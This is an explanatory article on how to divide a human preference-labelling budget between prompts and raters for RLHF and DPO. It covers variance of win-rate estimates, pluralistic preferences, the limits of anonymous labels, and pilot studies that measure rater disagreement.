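# Collecting preference comparisons when raters disagree: how to divide labels between prompts and raters

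## What a preference dataset is and what a labelling budget buys

A preference dataset is a collection of human judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that build large language models use these judgements to train models towards answers people prefer and to test whether one model answers better than another. Each judgement costs money because somebody has to read both responses, and people often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labellers OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

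A team that can pay for a fixed number of judgements can collect one on each of many prompts or several on each of fewer prompts. It also has to choose whether to use a few raters who each make many judgements or more raters who each make fewer. Both choices depend on whether the team regards disagreement as error to average out or as information worth keeping.

### From a comparison to a reward model

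The basic unit of a preference dataset is the comparison, which consists of one prompt and two responses. A rater reads both responses and picks the better one, and that choice is a label. Many interfaces ask for more. At Cohere, the company behind *Command A* (2025), raters first score each response from 1 to 5, then pick one of five options ranging from "much better" for one response, through a tie, to "much better" for the other. Developers usually discard most of this detail before training. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even early projects with an eight-point scale reduced the answers to a binary signal. Meta kept some of the detail for *Llama 2* (2023). Raters marked how strongly they preferred their choice, and training aimed for a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the preference was strong.

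The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first uses the labels to train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. The language model then produces responses, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) shows that several of them still fit the same kind of label with the same formula.

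That formula is the Bradley-Terry model. If the two responses have scores s_A and s_B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, meaning about 73 of 100 raters should pick A. Two raters drawn at random would agree only about 61% of the time, because they agree when both pick A (0.73 × 0.73) or both pick B (0.27 × 0.27). Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same results, because the formula uses only the difference. Pairwise data can therefore identify differences between scores but not their absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

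Training adjusts the reward model to make the training labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 for a label for A and 1.31 for a label for B, and the more surprising label has a larger effect on the scores. If three raters judge the comparison and split two to one for A, the score difference that best fits their labels is the logarithm of 2, about 0.69, which gives A a probability of two thirds. With only a single label for A, training on that comparison alone would keep increasing the difference without limit. Other comparisons limit the increase because the reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and opposite labels on similar comparisons counteract each other. A reward model can therefore learn from comparisons that only one person has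 judged.

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for who the rater is, so it gives the same 73–27 split whether each rater would choose A 73% of the time or 73% of raters would always choose A and the rest would always choose B. Raheja and Pochhi list such differences between raters among the ways real preferences violate the Bradley-Terry assumption.

### Counting a budget

Five numbers describe how a team has allocated its labels. B is the total number of labels, N is the number of distinct comparisons, K is the number of raters who judge each comparison, m is the total number of raters, and n is the number of labels each rater gives. In a balanced design, every comparison gets the same number of raters and every rater gives the same number of labels, so B = N × K = m × n.

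With a budget of B = 12,000 labels, the team can label 12,000 comparisons once each or 4,000 comparisons three times each. Separately, it can hire 120 raters who give 100 labels each or 1,200 raters who give 10 each. Any combination is possible as long as no rater judges the same comparison twice.

N counts comparisons, and a prompt can supply more than one. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. (That paper uses K for the number of responses ranked, not the number of raters.) The comparisons from one ranking overlapped so much that the reward model overfitted after one pass when the researchers shuffled them all into a single dataset, so they processed all the comparisons from a prompt together instead. Thirty-six comparisons on one prompt are worth far less than thirty-six on different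 prompts, and the arithmetic below assumes that each comparison has its own prompt.

### How precisely the labels measure a win rate

The simplest thing to learn from a preference dataset is a win rate, which is how often people prefer model A's response to model B's. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly sampled evaluator prefers one model over the other, leaving ties out. Cohere counts a tie as half a win. Either way, a team estimates the rate from a particular set of prompts and raters, and the variance of the estimate measures how much it would vary with other prompts and raters.

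In a balanced design that variance is about

σ_P²/N + σ_R²/m + σ_e²/B.

Statisticians call the three σ² quantities variance components. The first, σ_P², measures how much comparisons differ. Model A may win nearly always on coding prompts but seldom on poems, so a small sample of prompts can mislead, and only more comparisons will help. The second, σ_R², measures how much raters differ. Some people favour model A overall, perhaps because they like short answers, and if the team hires few people, their habits will affect the result however many labels each one gives. The third, σ_e², covers all other variation in a single label. Part of it is label noise, such as a lapse of attention or an arbitrary choice between two nearly equal responses. Another part can be a rater's lasting preference on that particular comparison. If each rater sees each comparison only once, the team cannot separate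 the two.

The formula comes from *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007), which studied data such as film ratings, where the same customers and films recur. The paper models each observation as the sum of an overall mean, a row effect (here the comparison), a column effect (the rater) and an error. The formula's divisors follow from the weight of each effect in the average. A comparison's effect appears in K of the B labels, so its weight is K/B, or 1/N, and averaging N independent effects with that weight gives a variance of σ_P²/N. A rater's effect has weight n/B, or 1/m, and each error has weight 1/B. The formula is approximate for yes-or-no labels because their noise depends on the probability of a yes.

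The examples from here on use σ_P² = 0.05, σ_R² = 0.02 and σ_e² = 0.18. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a single yes-or-no answer when the overall split is even. The square roots of the first two are standard deviations, so the win rate on a comparison typically differs from the average by about 22 percentage points, and a rater's tendency to choose A by about 14 points.

These values are illustrative, though the first has some support. Lee measured the variance between prompts for the same pairs of models and found a median of 0.066 on MT-Bench, a fixed set of curated prompts, and 0.102 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users bring their own. The Arena figure probably includes label noise as well, because its users rarely repeat a prompt. The evidence for the rater value is thinner. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) fitted separate worker and item effects to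 existing human evaluations. In both its low-variance and its high-variance example, ratings of one model relative to another varied less across workers than across items. But ratings and choices are on different scales, so the rater value of 0.02 remains an assumption that a team should replace with its own measurement.

Suppose 120 raters share 4,000 comparisons, and each comparison is judged three times. With these values, the comparisons contribute 0.05/4,000 = 0.0000125 to the variance of the estimated win rate, the raters 0.02/120 = 0.000167 and the remainder 0.18/12,000 = 0.000015. The total is 0.000194, which gives a standard error of √0.000194 = 0.0139, so the estimated win rate will usually be within about 2.8 percentage points of the true one.

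| Comparisons (N) | Raters per comparison (K) | Raters (m) | Labels per rater (n) | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 1 | 120 | 100 | 1.36 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 120 | 100 | 1.39 |
| 12,000 | 1 | 1,200 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 1,200 | 10 | 0.66 |

All four designs use 12,000 labels. A team that treated the labels as independent, ignoring the repeated raters and comparisons, would report a standard error of 0.46 points for each design, which is about a third of the correct figure for the designs with 120 raters. Owen found the same kind of error in the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling one observation at a time. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports a similar result for human ratings of AI outputs. Analyses that tracked each rater's behaviour across items needed larger budgets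 to reach a significant result than an analysis that did not.

In real projects, some raters usually do far more work than others. Owen's general version of the formula handles this by replacing n with an average that gives busy raters more weight. Suppose 20 of the 120 raters give 300 labels each and the other 100 give 60 each. The total is still 12,000, but the weighted average is 180 labels per rater instead of 100, so the rater term is as large as it would be if 67 raters shared the work equally.

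The formula also assumes that the raters are a sample from a larger group whose opinion matters. If a company cares only about its own panel of ten experts' verdict, differences between those experts are not sampling error. This distinction comes from generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies to language models acting as raters. The procedure is to estimate the variance components from a study, then use them to project how dependable other designs would be.

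All of this concerns estimating an average. Training a reward model is harder because the model must score responses to prompts that nobody has labelled, so its accuracy depends on how well it generalises from its training comparisons. Meta's researchers found that reward model accuracy could fall quickly when the language model improved and began to write responses unlike those in the training data, so they gathered fresh comparisons before each new round. They also found that accuracy was still rising with more data when the collection ended. Extra comparisons may therefore help a reward model more than the term σ_P²/N implies, but finding out how much more takes experiments.

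### How one label per comparison became usual

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gave most comparisons to a single rater. About 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which was used to check and calibrate the raters. Where there were enough shared comparisons, taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually collected one label, "in order to maximize label throughput". Their filtering results give that choice some support. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones, but leaving them out made it worse. Two years later the InstructGPT team, with about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts for the reward model, also had most comparisons labelled once, and gave cost as the reason.

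Meta's procedure for Llama 2 also favoured labelling new prompts over labelling the same prompt again. Raters wrote a prompt themselves and then chose between two responses to it. The team preferred this binary choice to richer schemes mainly because it brought in more varied prompts, and it gathered about 1.4 million comparisons. Someone who has written the prompt can label the responses with little extra work, but a second label requires another person to read the whole exchange, which averaged nearly four turns. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar process over six rounds, in which raters could also edit the response they had chosen.

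Labels also lose value as the model changes, because developers want comparisons of responses from their current model. Lambert describes a vendor contract of roughly $500,000 that delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. A team on that schedule has little reason to have last week's comparisons labelled again.

Little is publicly known about how the leading companies now collect preference data. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) read the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to September 2025. Most of the useful detail came from the early papers. For the 2025 releases, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, Chalkidis found no figure for the volume of human preference data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected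 it. Lambert adds that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is also unknown. We can only guess whether single labelling is still the norm at these companies.

Some researchers treat one label per comparison as the normal case. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) start from MultiPref, which has four labels per comparison, and keep one at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". Arena Webdev Preferences, released with *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), contains 6,858 comparisons of websites, each with a single verdict from the user who asked for the site. The number of labels per rater varies more. In the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 raters judged a median of 67 comparisons each.

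Some projects have made the opposite choice, or both choices at once. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how alike language models' answers are, collected 12,500 labels, close to the budget in the example above, but used them on only 500 comparisons with 25 raters each. The aim was to see the spread of opinion on open-ended questions, which one label per comparison cannot show. The emotion-recognition contest in *MER 2026* (2026) offers one training set of 574 comparisons decided by majority vote and another of 2,096 with a single rater each. For the test set, the organisers had three raters label each of 1,000 comparisons and kept the 380 that had a consensus.

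Because comparisons are usually labelled only once, researchers have little data on disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent judgements of every response and found that many open datasets did not have them. It discarded most of the comparisons in one dataset it used because only one person had judged each. Datasets with several raters per comparison often publish an aggregate without recording who gave which label. *Whose Gold?* (2026) gives HelpSteer2 as an example and says that few datasets keep individual labels. PRISM records its participants but assigns only one to each conversation, so no two of them judge the same item.

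## Deciding what to learn: an average, a spread of opinion or each person's preference

Suppose 51% of a model's users prefer response A to response B, the other 49% prefer B, and all of them would answer the same way if asked again. A system that always gives A disappoints 49% of users. Mixing the two responses in proportion to the votes doesn't help, because a random response matches a random user's preference only about 50% of the time (0.51 × 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.49). A system that knew each user's preference could satisfy everyone. If the split came from people who barely see a difference and would each pick A 51% of the time, always giving A would hardly disappoint anyone.

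A team can use its labels to learn one policy for everyone, where a policy is a language model's way of choosing responses. It can instead learn the distribution of opinion on each comparison, so that the model can present both sides of a question or a tester can report that people are split. Or it can learn each person's preferences, so that different users get different responses.

These goals need different records. For a single policy, one label per comparison may be enough, although some versions of the goal also require knowing which labels came from the same person. A model of each person needs a rater identifier on every label and enough labels from each rater to reveal their tastes. For personalised reward models, which fit some parameters to each rater, knowing who gave each label matters more than having several raters label the same comparison.

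To learn the distribution of opinion, a team needs several people to judge the same comparison and has to keep their separate votes, because a majority label is the same for a 51–49 split as for a 99–1 split. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* considers k raters drawn at random, each with a reward model that reproduces their choices. The share of those models that prefer a response estimates the population's share with an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k), so the typical error is at most 10 percentage points with 25 raters and 5 points with 100. The same arithmetic applies to votes counted directly. Telling a 51–49 split from an even one would take about 10,000 raters on a single comparison, so a team can learn only that opinion is roughly even.

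A forced choice also doesn't record whether the people who prefer B would be content with A. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most of the raters accepted. One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. However, participants accepted 65% of the responses they rated (625 of 963), and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more with majority support. The study is good evidence that people often accept several answers, but the 79% figure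 cannot show that their disagreements follow cultural or regional lines.

### What pooled labels teach a single policy

A team that wants only one policy still has to decide how that policy should treat people who disagree. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divide the population into types of people, each with its own rewards for the possible responses. These rewards are the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. They look for the policy with the highest average reward across the population, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

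Shirali and colleagues chose the average because its ranking of responses stays the same when a constant is added to all of one type's rewards. Such a change would not affect that type's choices, since labels reveal only differences between a person's rewards. Adding 10 to all of one type's rewards would shift every response's average by the same amount, but it could change the ranking under a rule that scores each response by the reward of its least satisfied type. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards give rankings that are unaffected by such changes. Equal weight for each person is then the natural choice, though they accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more.

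Most of the analysis concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method that skips the separate reward model. DPO scores a response by dividing the probability that the current model gives it by the probability that the starting model gave it, then taking the logarithm and multiplying by a constant. Training then applies the usual Bradley-Terry penalty to these scores.

With enough data, DPO ranks responses by reward if everyone shares the same rewards, and by Borda count if people differ. Shirali and colleagues show the Borda count result by adapting one from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. The Borda count of a response is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to an alternative drawn at random from the responses in the dataset. DPO produces this ranking because training settles where each response's predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives,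 equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses by how often they win. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary reward model.

Win rates reflect how many people prefer a response, but give little weight to how strongly. In one of the paper's examples, three equally common types of people judge summaries. Type 1 strongly favours long ones, type 2 strongly favours short ones, and type 3 slightly prefers medium ones.

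| Summary | Reward, type 1 | Reward, type 2 | Reward, type 3 | Average reward | Win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest win rate. Types 1 and 3 each choose it over the short one 73% of the time and type 2 does so 5% of the time, which averages to 50.3%. A team would need about 100,000 labels on that one pair to distinguish this lead from a tie, so in a real dataset the ranking would depend on chance.

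In another of their examples, nine people in ten slightly prefer a response (reward 1, against 0.5 for the alternative) that the tenth finds offensive (−10 against 0.5). The offensive response has the lower average reward, −0.1 against 0.5, but wins 56% of comparisons, a lead large enough to establish with a few hundred labels.

Borda count also depends on which responses the team chose to compare. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two types of rater and three responses in which raising the third response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. This effect remains even with unlimited labels.

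To see how often it might matter, they estimated rewards from Pew Research Center surveys, treating political leaning as a person's type. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking on 306 of 1,519 questions (20%) and the top answer on 136. But on most questions the Borda ranking agreed with the ranking by average reward, possibly because the political groups answered alike. The gap between the two targets therefore matters mainly for prompts on which groups differ sharply.

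### Why anonymous labels cannot reveal the average

A better training method cannot recover the average reward from the same labels, as a small example shows. In one population, everyone picks A over B 54% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.16 in favour of A. In another, two thirds of people pick A 80% of the time (a difference of 1.39) and one third pick it 2% of the time (a difference of −3.89). If each label comes from a new, unidentified person, 54% of the labels favour A in both populations, since ⅔ × 0.80 + ⅓ × 0.02 = 0.54. But the average difference is +0.16 in the uniform population, which favours A, and −0.37 in the divided one, which favours B. No method can tell from the labels alone which population they came from.

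Shirali and colleagues prove a general version. They start with any population, make all but a small fraction of its people indifferent, and multiply the rewards of that fraction so that the average stays the same. As the fraction shrinks, the labels approach coin flips. Every ranking by average reward can therefore produce almost the same labels, so no method can do reliably better than guessing on all of them. The result holds for any preference model in which the chance of choosing a response changes smoothly with the difference in rewards.

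How serious this problem is depends on whether average reward is the right target. The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses, so it can underestimate how much a careless rater cares and overestimate the importance of a firm but trivial taste. A team that distrusts this inference can aim for something it can determine from anonymous labels, such as the response that wins most often or the one that beats each alternative by a majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats DPO this way, as a method of picking winners from a tournament in which each label is the result of one match, and suggests borrowing other tournament rules from voting theory. The team still has to choose the alternatives carefully, because adding a response can change a Borda ranking.

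*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average. The response with the higher average reward then always wins a majority of labels, so a team needs to learn only which response most people choose. The method replaces the usual penalty with one that counts only whether the model picked the same response as the rater, and it works with anonymous labels and one rater per comparison.

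They also show that, under a simplifying assumption about the data, training on pooled labels with the usual penalty weights each person by how variable their choices are. People with strong preferences, who nearly always choose the same way, therefore have little influence. In simulations that did not impose symmetry, using "digital twins" (artificial raters calibrated to real people), the new method cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% of comparisons to 8%. But the method would still choose A in the divided population above, where a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. Teams that expect such minorities, for instance on offensive content, should not rely on the symmetry assumption.

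### What a team gains by recording who gave each label

Linking labels from the same person supplies some of the missing information. In the uniform population, a person who judged the comparison twice would pick A both times with probability 0.54 × 0.54, or 29%. In the divided population, the probability is ⅔ × 0.80² + ⅓ × 0.02², or 43%. Pairs of labels from one person therefore reveal the split, even though A's total share of labels is the same in both populations.

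Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct DPO. The method's basic error is to treat the average of people's choice probabilities as if it were the choice probability of a person with average rewards. With σ for the Bradley-Terry (logistic) function, Δ for one person's reward difference and Δ̄ for its average, a better approximation is

average of σ(Δ) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) × Var(Δ).

DPO uses only the term σ(Δ̄). The extra term depends on how much people's reward differences vary, and the paper proves that no standard estimator can find that variance from anonymous labels. With linked labels, the team trains a second model to predict how often the same person will choose a given response in each of two comparisons. Applying this model to the same comparison twice gives the average squared choice probability. Subtracting the square of the average probability gives the variance of people's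 choice probabilities, and dividing by σ′(Δ̄)² converts this into the variance of their reward differences.

No rater has to judge the same comparison twice, because the second model learns from pairs of different comparisons. The team needs only an identifier for each rater and at least two labels from each. All four designs in the earlier 12,000-label example meet that condition, so the team can apply the correction without changing the number of comparisons or raters.

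The correction is approximate and works best when people's rewards are close together. In the divided population, the formula gives a variance of 2.3 for the reward difference, but the true value is 6.2. In the paper's simulation, which had 40 prompts, 40 possible responses and three types of people, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise that was not the best response on average. The corrected version moved towards the best responses, and moved further when the researchers made the correction stronger than their theory prescribed. The formula's underestimate of the variance may help to explain why the stronger correction worked better.

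One method learns the average reward difference exactly, but it needs a label from every type of person on every comparison, and it learns only from comparisons on which all of them agree. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds that someone chooses A over B are e^Δ, where Δ is their reward for A minus their reward for B. Multiplying these odds across all the types gives the odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B, which are e raised to the sum of the reward differences. Taking the log of those odds gives the sum, and dividing by the number of types gives the average.

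In the divided population, the method recovers the correct average but discards most of the comparisons. Take two raters who choose A 80% of the time and one who chooses it 2% of the time. They vote unanimously for A 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.02 = 1.3% of the time and for B 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.98 = 3.9% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio is −1.12, and a third of that is −0.37, the correct average, which favours B. A majority vote of the same raters would favour A 65% of the time. But the team would discard 95% of its comparisons, so 12,000 labels on 4,000 comparisons like this one would leave about 208 comparisons.

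Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, any DPO-style penalty guaranteed to find the best policy must ignore every comparison with a split vote. To use every label, they instead train a reward model for each type, average the models' scores and use the averages to relabel the data for DPO. This requires training and storing several models. Both methods assume that the team knows which types exist and can recruit raters from each.

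The researchers tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, using real prompts and responses from a public dataset and artificial raters. There were three types of rater, which preferred long, short and medium texts. For the baseline, a randomly chosen type labelled each comparison once. For the unanimity method, they drew a label from each type and repeated the draw until all three agreed.

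| Training method | One label from a random type | Unanimous label from three types |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The percentages, averaged over five runs, show how often the trained model ranked two responses in the same order as the true average reward on 17,104 test comparisons. The unanimous labels did better in every run, although the gain for DPO varied from 1.0 to 8.7 points.

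Both arms had 160,800 training comparisons, but the baseline used 160,800 labels and the unanimity method used at least 482,400. The paper does not give the true total, which must be much higher because the researchers redrew every split vote. Even if all three types were indifferent, they would agree in only one draw out of four, so a comparison would take 12 labels on average. The experiment shows that unanimous labels are better for learning the average, but it is no evidence that a team with a fixed budget should buy them instead of covering more comparisons. A team with human raters would also have to find new people for each draw, since the same people would remember their answers.

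### Ties and choices among three responses

A team can also get more from each label by changing what it asks raters. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that labels can't reveal the mix of preferences in a population if each person judges only one pair of responses, even with infinitely many people. The proof uses a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite tastes of the other half. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

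Asking each person to pick the best of three responses can separate disagreement from indifference. Suppose half of the people give short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and the other half give them 4, 2 and 0. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when people see all three, the standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model predicts that only 12% choose the medium summary, compared with 33% under indifference. Chidambaram and colleagues, drawing on earlier work in econometrics, show that a single choice among three from each person can identify the full distribution of preferences. The result assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the responses, and that the responses vary enough in those features.

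The proof assumes an unlimited number of people, so it doesn't show how many a team needs. Each label also costs more because raters must read a third response. Still, the change suits a team whose raters are strangers who each answer once, since it needs neither identifiers nor several raters per comparison. Some projects already collect judgments on three or more responses per prompt. InstructGPT, for example, collected rankings of several responses and split them into pairs for training.

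Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split on a forced choice can come from raters who see no difference between the responses or cannot compare them, as well as from raters who disagree. They also prove that letting raters abstain reveals how many see no difference or cannot compare.

When each rater judges many comparisons, a team can use ordinary two-way labels to look for types of people. Chidambaram and colleagues use all of a rater's labels to estimate the probability that the rater belongs to each type. They then train a separate language model for each type, weighting each rater's labels by that probability, and repeat both steps.

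To combine the models into one policy, they minimise the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the reward it loses by not having its own best policy. Shirali and colleagues defend maximising the average instead. Their objection to rules based on the least satisfied group doesn't apply here, because regret is a difference between two rewards of the same type, so an added constant cancels out. Labels can therefore support either aim, and a team needs other grounds for choosing between the highest average and the smallest loss for the worst-off group.

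### What raters are for

Whether to learn an average, a spread of opinion or each person's preference depends partly on why a team asks raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may give evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as a representative group, so that their decision counts even when the designers disagree with it. Each role leads to a different way of hiring raters and treating their disagreements.

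| Role of raters | Whom to hire | How to check the labels | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who choose as the designers would | Against the designers' own labels | Majority |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | By agreement between raters | Majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Agreement is the wrong test | Share of votes |
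| Authority | A random, representative sample | Agreement is the wrong test | By whatever rule is fair, perhaps majority |

InstructGPT is Coyne's clearest example of extension. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they favoured labellers who agreed with them when hiring. When the goal is to match the designers' preferences, a 51–49 split indicates unclear instructions or a close call, and the designers can settle it themselves. A team that wants to know what the public finds offensive would treat the same split as a result to report.

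There is a good case for a single standard on many tasks. The right dose of a medicine doesn't depend on how many people like the answer, and a model that told different users different doses would be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues also prefer one policy where a shared idea of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, and see no alternative where the system cannot tell what type of person is using it. Coyne gives two arguments for letting the designers set the standard. A company has a legitimate interest in its product's responses, especially their style, and designers who make the decisions remain clearly responsible for the harm that results.

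The main argument against using the designers' standard is legitimacy. On politically contested questions, such as whether a model should take a position at all, it would leave the decision to a few people whom nobody chose. Coyne recommends giving representative raters authority over such questions. That argument supports asking the public but leaves open how to use their answers. A representative group can still vote for a single rule that binds everyone, as legislatures do. Personalisation is a separate decision, and the case for it is strongest on matters of taste, where one user's choice has little effect on anyone else.

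Teams go wrong when they mix the roles. A company that removes raters for disagreeing with its staff cannot present the remaining labels as the public's view. Coyne warns that such a claim could also shift the blame for harmful outputs onto raters who never had the power to decide. The proposed remedy is to collect labels separately for each quality, with style judged by the designers' standard, offensiveness by a representative sample and factual accuracy by people who know the subject. These collections have to share the budget, so a team that divides 12,000 labels equally among four qualities gets 3,000 for each. The team still has to decide how much each quality should count when they conflict.

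## Running a pilot to separate lasting disagreement from noise

As the 51–49 example showed, a nearly even split can come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences or from people who waver because they barely see a difference. It can also come from people who have no preference but pick a response because the form requires it.

Asking 1,000 more people once each would leave the split close to even in all three cases. A pilot, a small trial run before the main collection, can separate the cases if it has some raters judge the same comparison twice and lets raters decline to choose.

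### What a forced choice leaves out

Saravanan and colleagues use three numbers to describe a comparison. They code an answer as +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for anything else, such as a tie or a refusal. Each rater has a tendency m, the average of the answers they would give if asked many times. The aggregate preference μ is the average of m across raters. The persistent disagreement τ is the variance of m across raters, so it is 0 if everyone has the same tendency and 1 if half the raters always choose A and the other half always choose B. The non-binary mass α is the expected share of answers coded 0.

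When the form allows only A or B, raters in the model whose answer would be 0 choose either one with equal probability. The share of labels for A is then (1 + μ)/2, which doesn't depend on τ or α. All three populations below split 50–50.

| Raters | μ | τ | α | How often a rater gives a different answer the second time | How many abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly indifferent, leaning one way or the other each time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
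| Two firm camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| No preference, but the form requires a choice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

A team needs both repeats and an abstain option to distinguish raters in the two camps, raters who waver, and raters with no preference. Repeats identify the camps, and the abstain option then separates the raters with no preference from those who waver.

Uneven splits are ambiguous too. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a 70–30 split, which gives μ = 0.4, is compatible with any α up to 0.6 and any τ up to 0.84 − α. When two populations produce the same labels, any test based on those labels will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, no matter how many labels the team collects.

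It is optimistic to assume that raters with no preference choose as if flipping a fair coin. If 30% of raters have no preference and 70% of those pick the longer response, that response gets a share 6 percentage points higher than it would with a fair coin, and we can no longer recover even μ from forced choices. Showing the responses in random order makes a habit of picking the left-hand one equivalent to a fair coin, but it doesn't correct for a habit of picking the longer one.

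### Asking the same rater twice

With answers coded +1 and −1, the product of two answers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. The rate of disagreement is therefore (1 − the average product)/2. Two different raters answer independently, so their average product is μ × μ. For one rater who answers twice it is m², and the average of m² across raters is μ² + τ, by the definition of variance. This gives

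disagreement between different raters = (1 − μ²)/2

disagreement of a rater with themselves = (1 − μ² − τ)/2.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves τ/2.

Suppose different raters disagree 40% of the time and individual raters contradict themselves 15% of the time. The difference is 0.25, and τ is twice that, 0.5. The 40% also gives μ² = 0.2, so μ is about 0.45 and roughly 72% of labels favour one response. The variance of a label coded this way is 1 − μ² = 0.8, so lasting differences between raters account for 0.5/0.8, or about 63% of it. The 15% also limits α, the share of answers from people with no preference. They contradict themselves half the time, so α can be at most 0.30.

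The rule also works on averages, so a team can pool the two disagreement rates over all the comparisons in a pilot to get the average τ. Estimating τ for a single comparison takes far more data. Saravanan and colleagues ran simulations in which a program had to decide, for each comparison, whether to average out the disagreement, personalise, or ask for richer feedback. Each comparison had 512 anonymous labels, up to 64 repeated pairs and up to 64 answers from raters who could abstain. The program did little better than chance with the anonymous labels alone, and it chose reliably only when it also had both the repeated pairs and the answers from raters who could abstain. The paper's mathematical guarantee requires even more data. At the margins used in the simulation, being right about one comparison with 95% confidence would take about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 anonymous labels. The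 guarantee is conservative, but a team still can't expect to classify individual comparisons from a handful of labels.

Having only a few labels per comparison also biases the estimate of τ downward. If a team estimates μ from the vote on a comparison and squares it, the square is too large on average, because a few votes rarely split as evenly as the population does. This makes τ too small by (1 − μ²)/n, where n is the number of labels on one comparison, not the number per rater. With four labels and μ² = 0.2, the shortfall is 0.2, so a true τ of 0.5 would appear as 0.3. Adding more comparisons doesn't remove this bias.

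The paper's correction replaces the squared estimate with (n × the squared estimate − 1)/(n − 1). Counting pairs of raters gives the same result, so a team that does this needs no further correction. In a 3–1 vote, three of the six possible pairs disagree, which is 50%. Calculating the disagreement rate from the vote shares instead gives 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5%, which is too low.

All the paper's tests use synthetic data generated from its own model, so they confirm the mathematics but cannot show whether real raters behave as the model assumes. The most doubtful assumption is that raters answer afresh when they see a comparison a second time. If they remember their first choice and repeat it, they appear too consistent and the estimate of τ is too high. If a third of the second answers in the example were repeated from memory, a third of the changes would have gone unseen. The true rate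 of self-contradiction would then be 22.5%, and τ would be 0.35 instead of 0.5.

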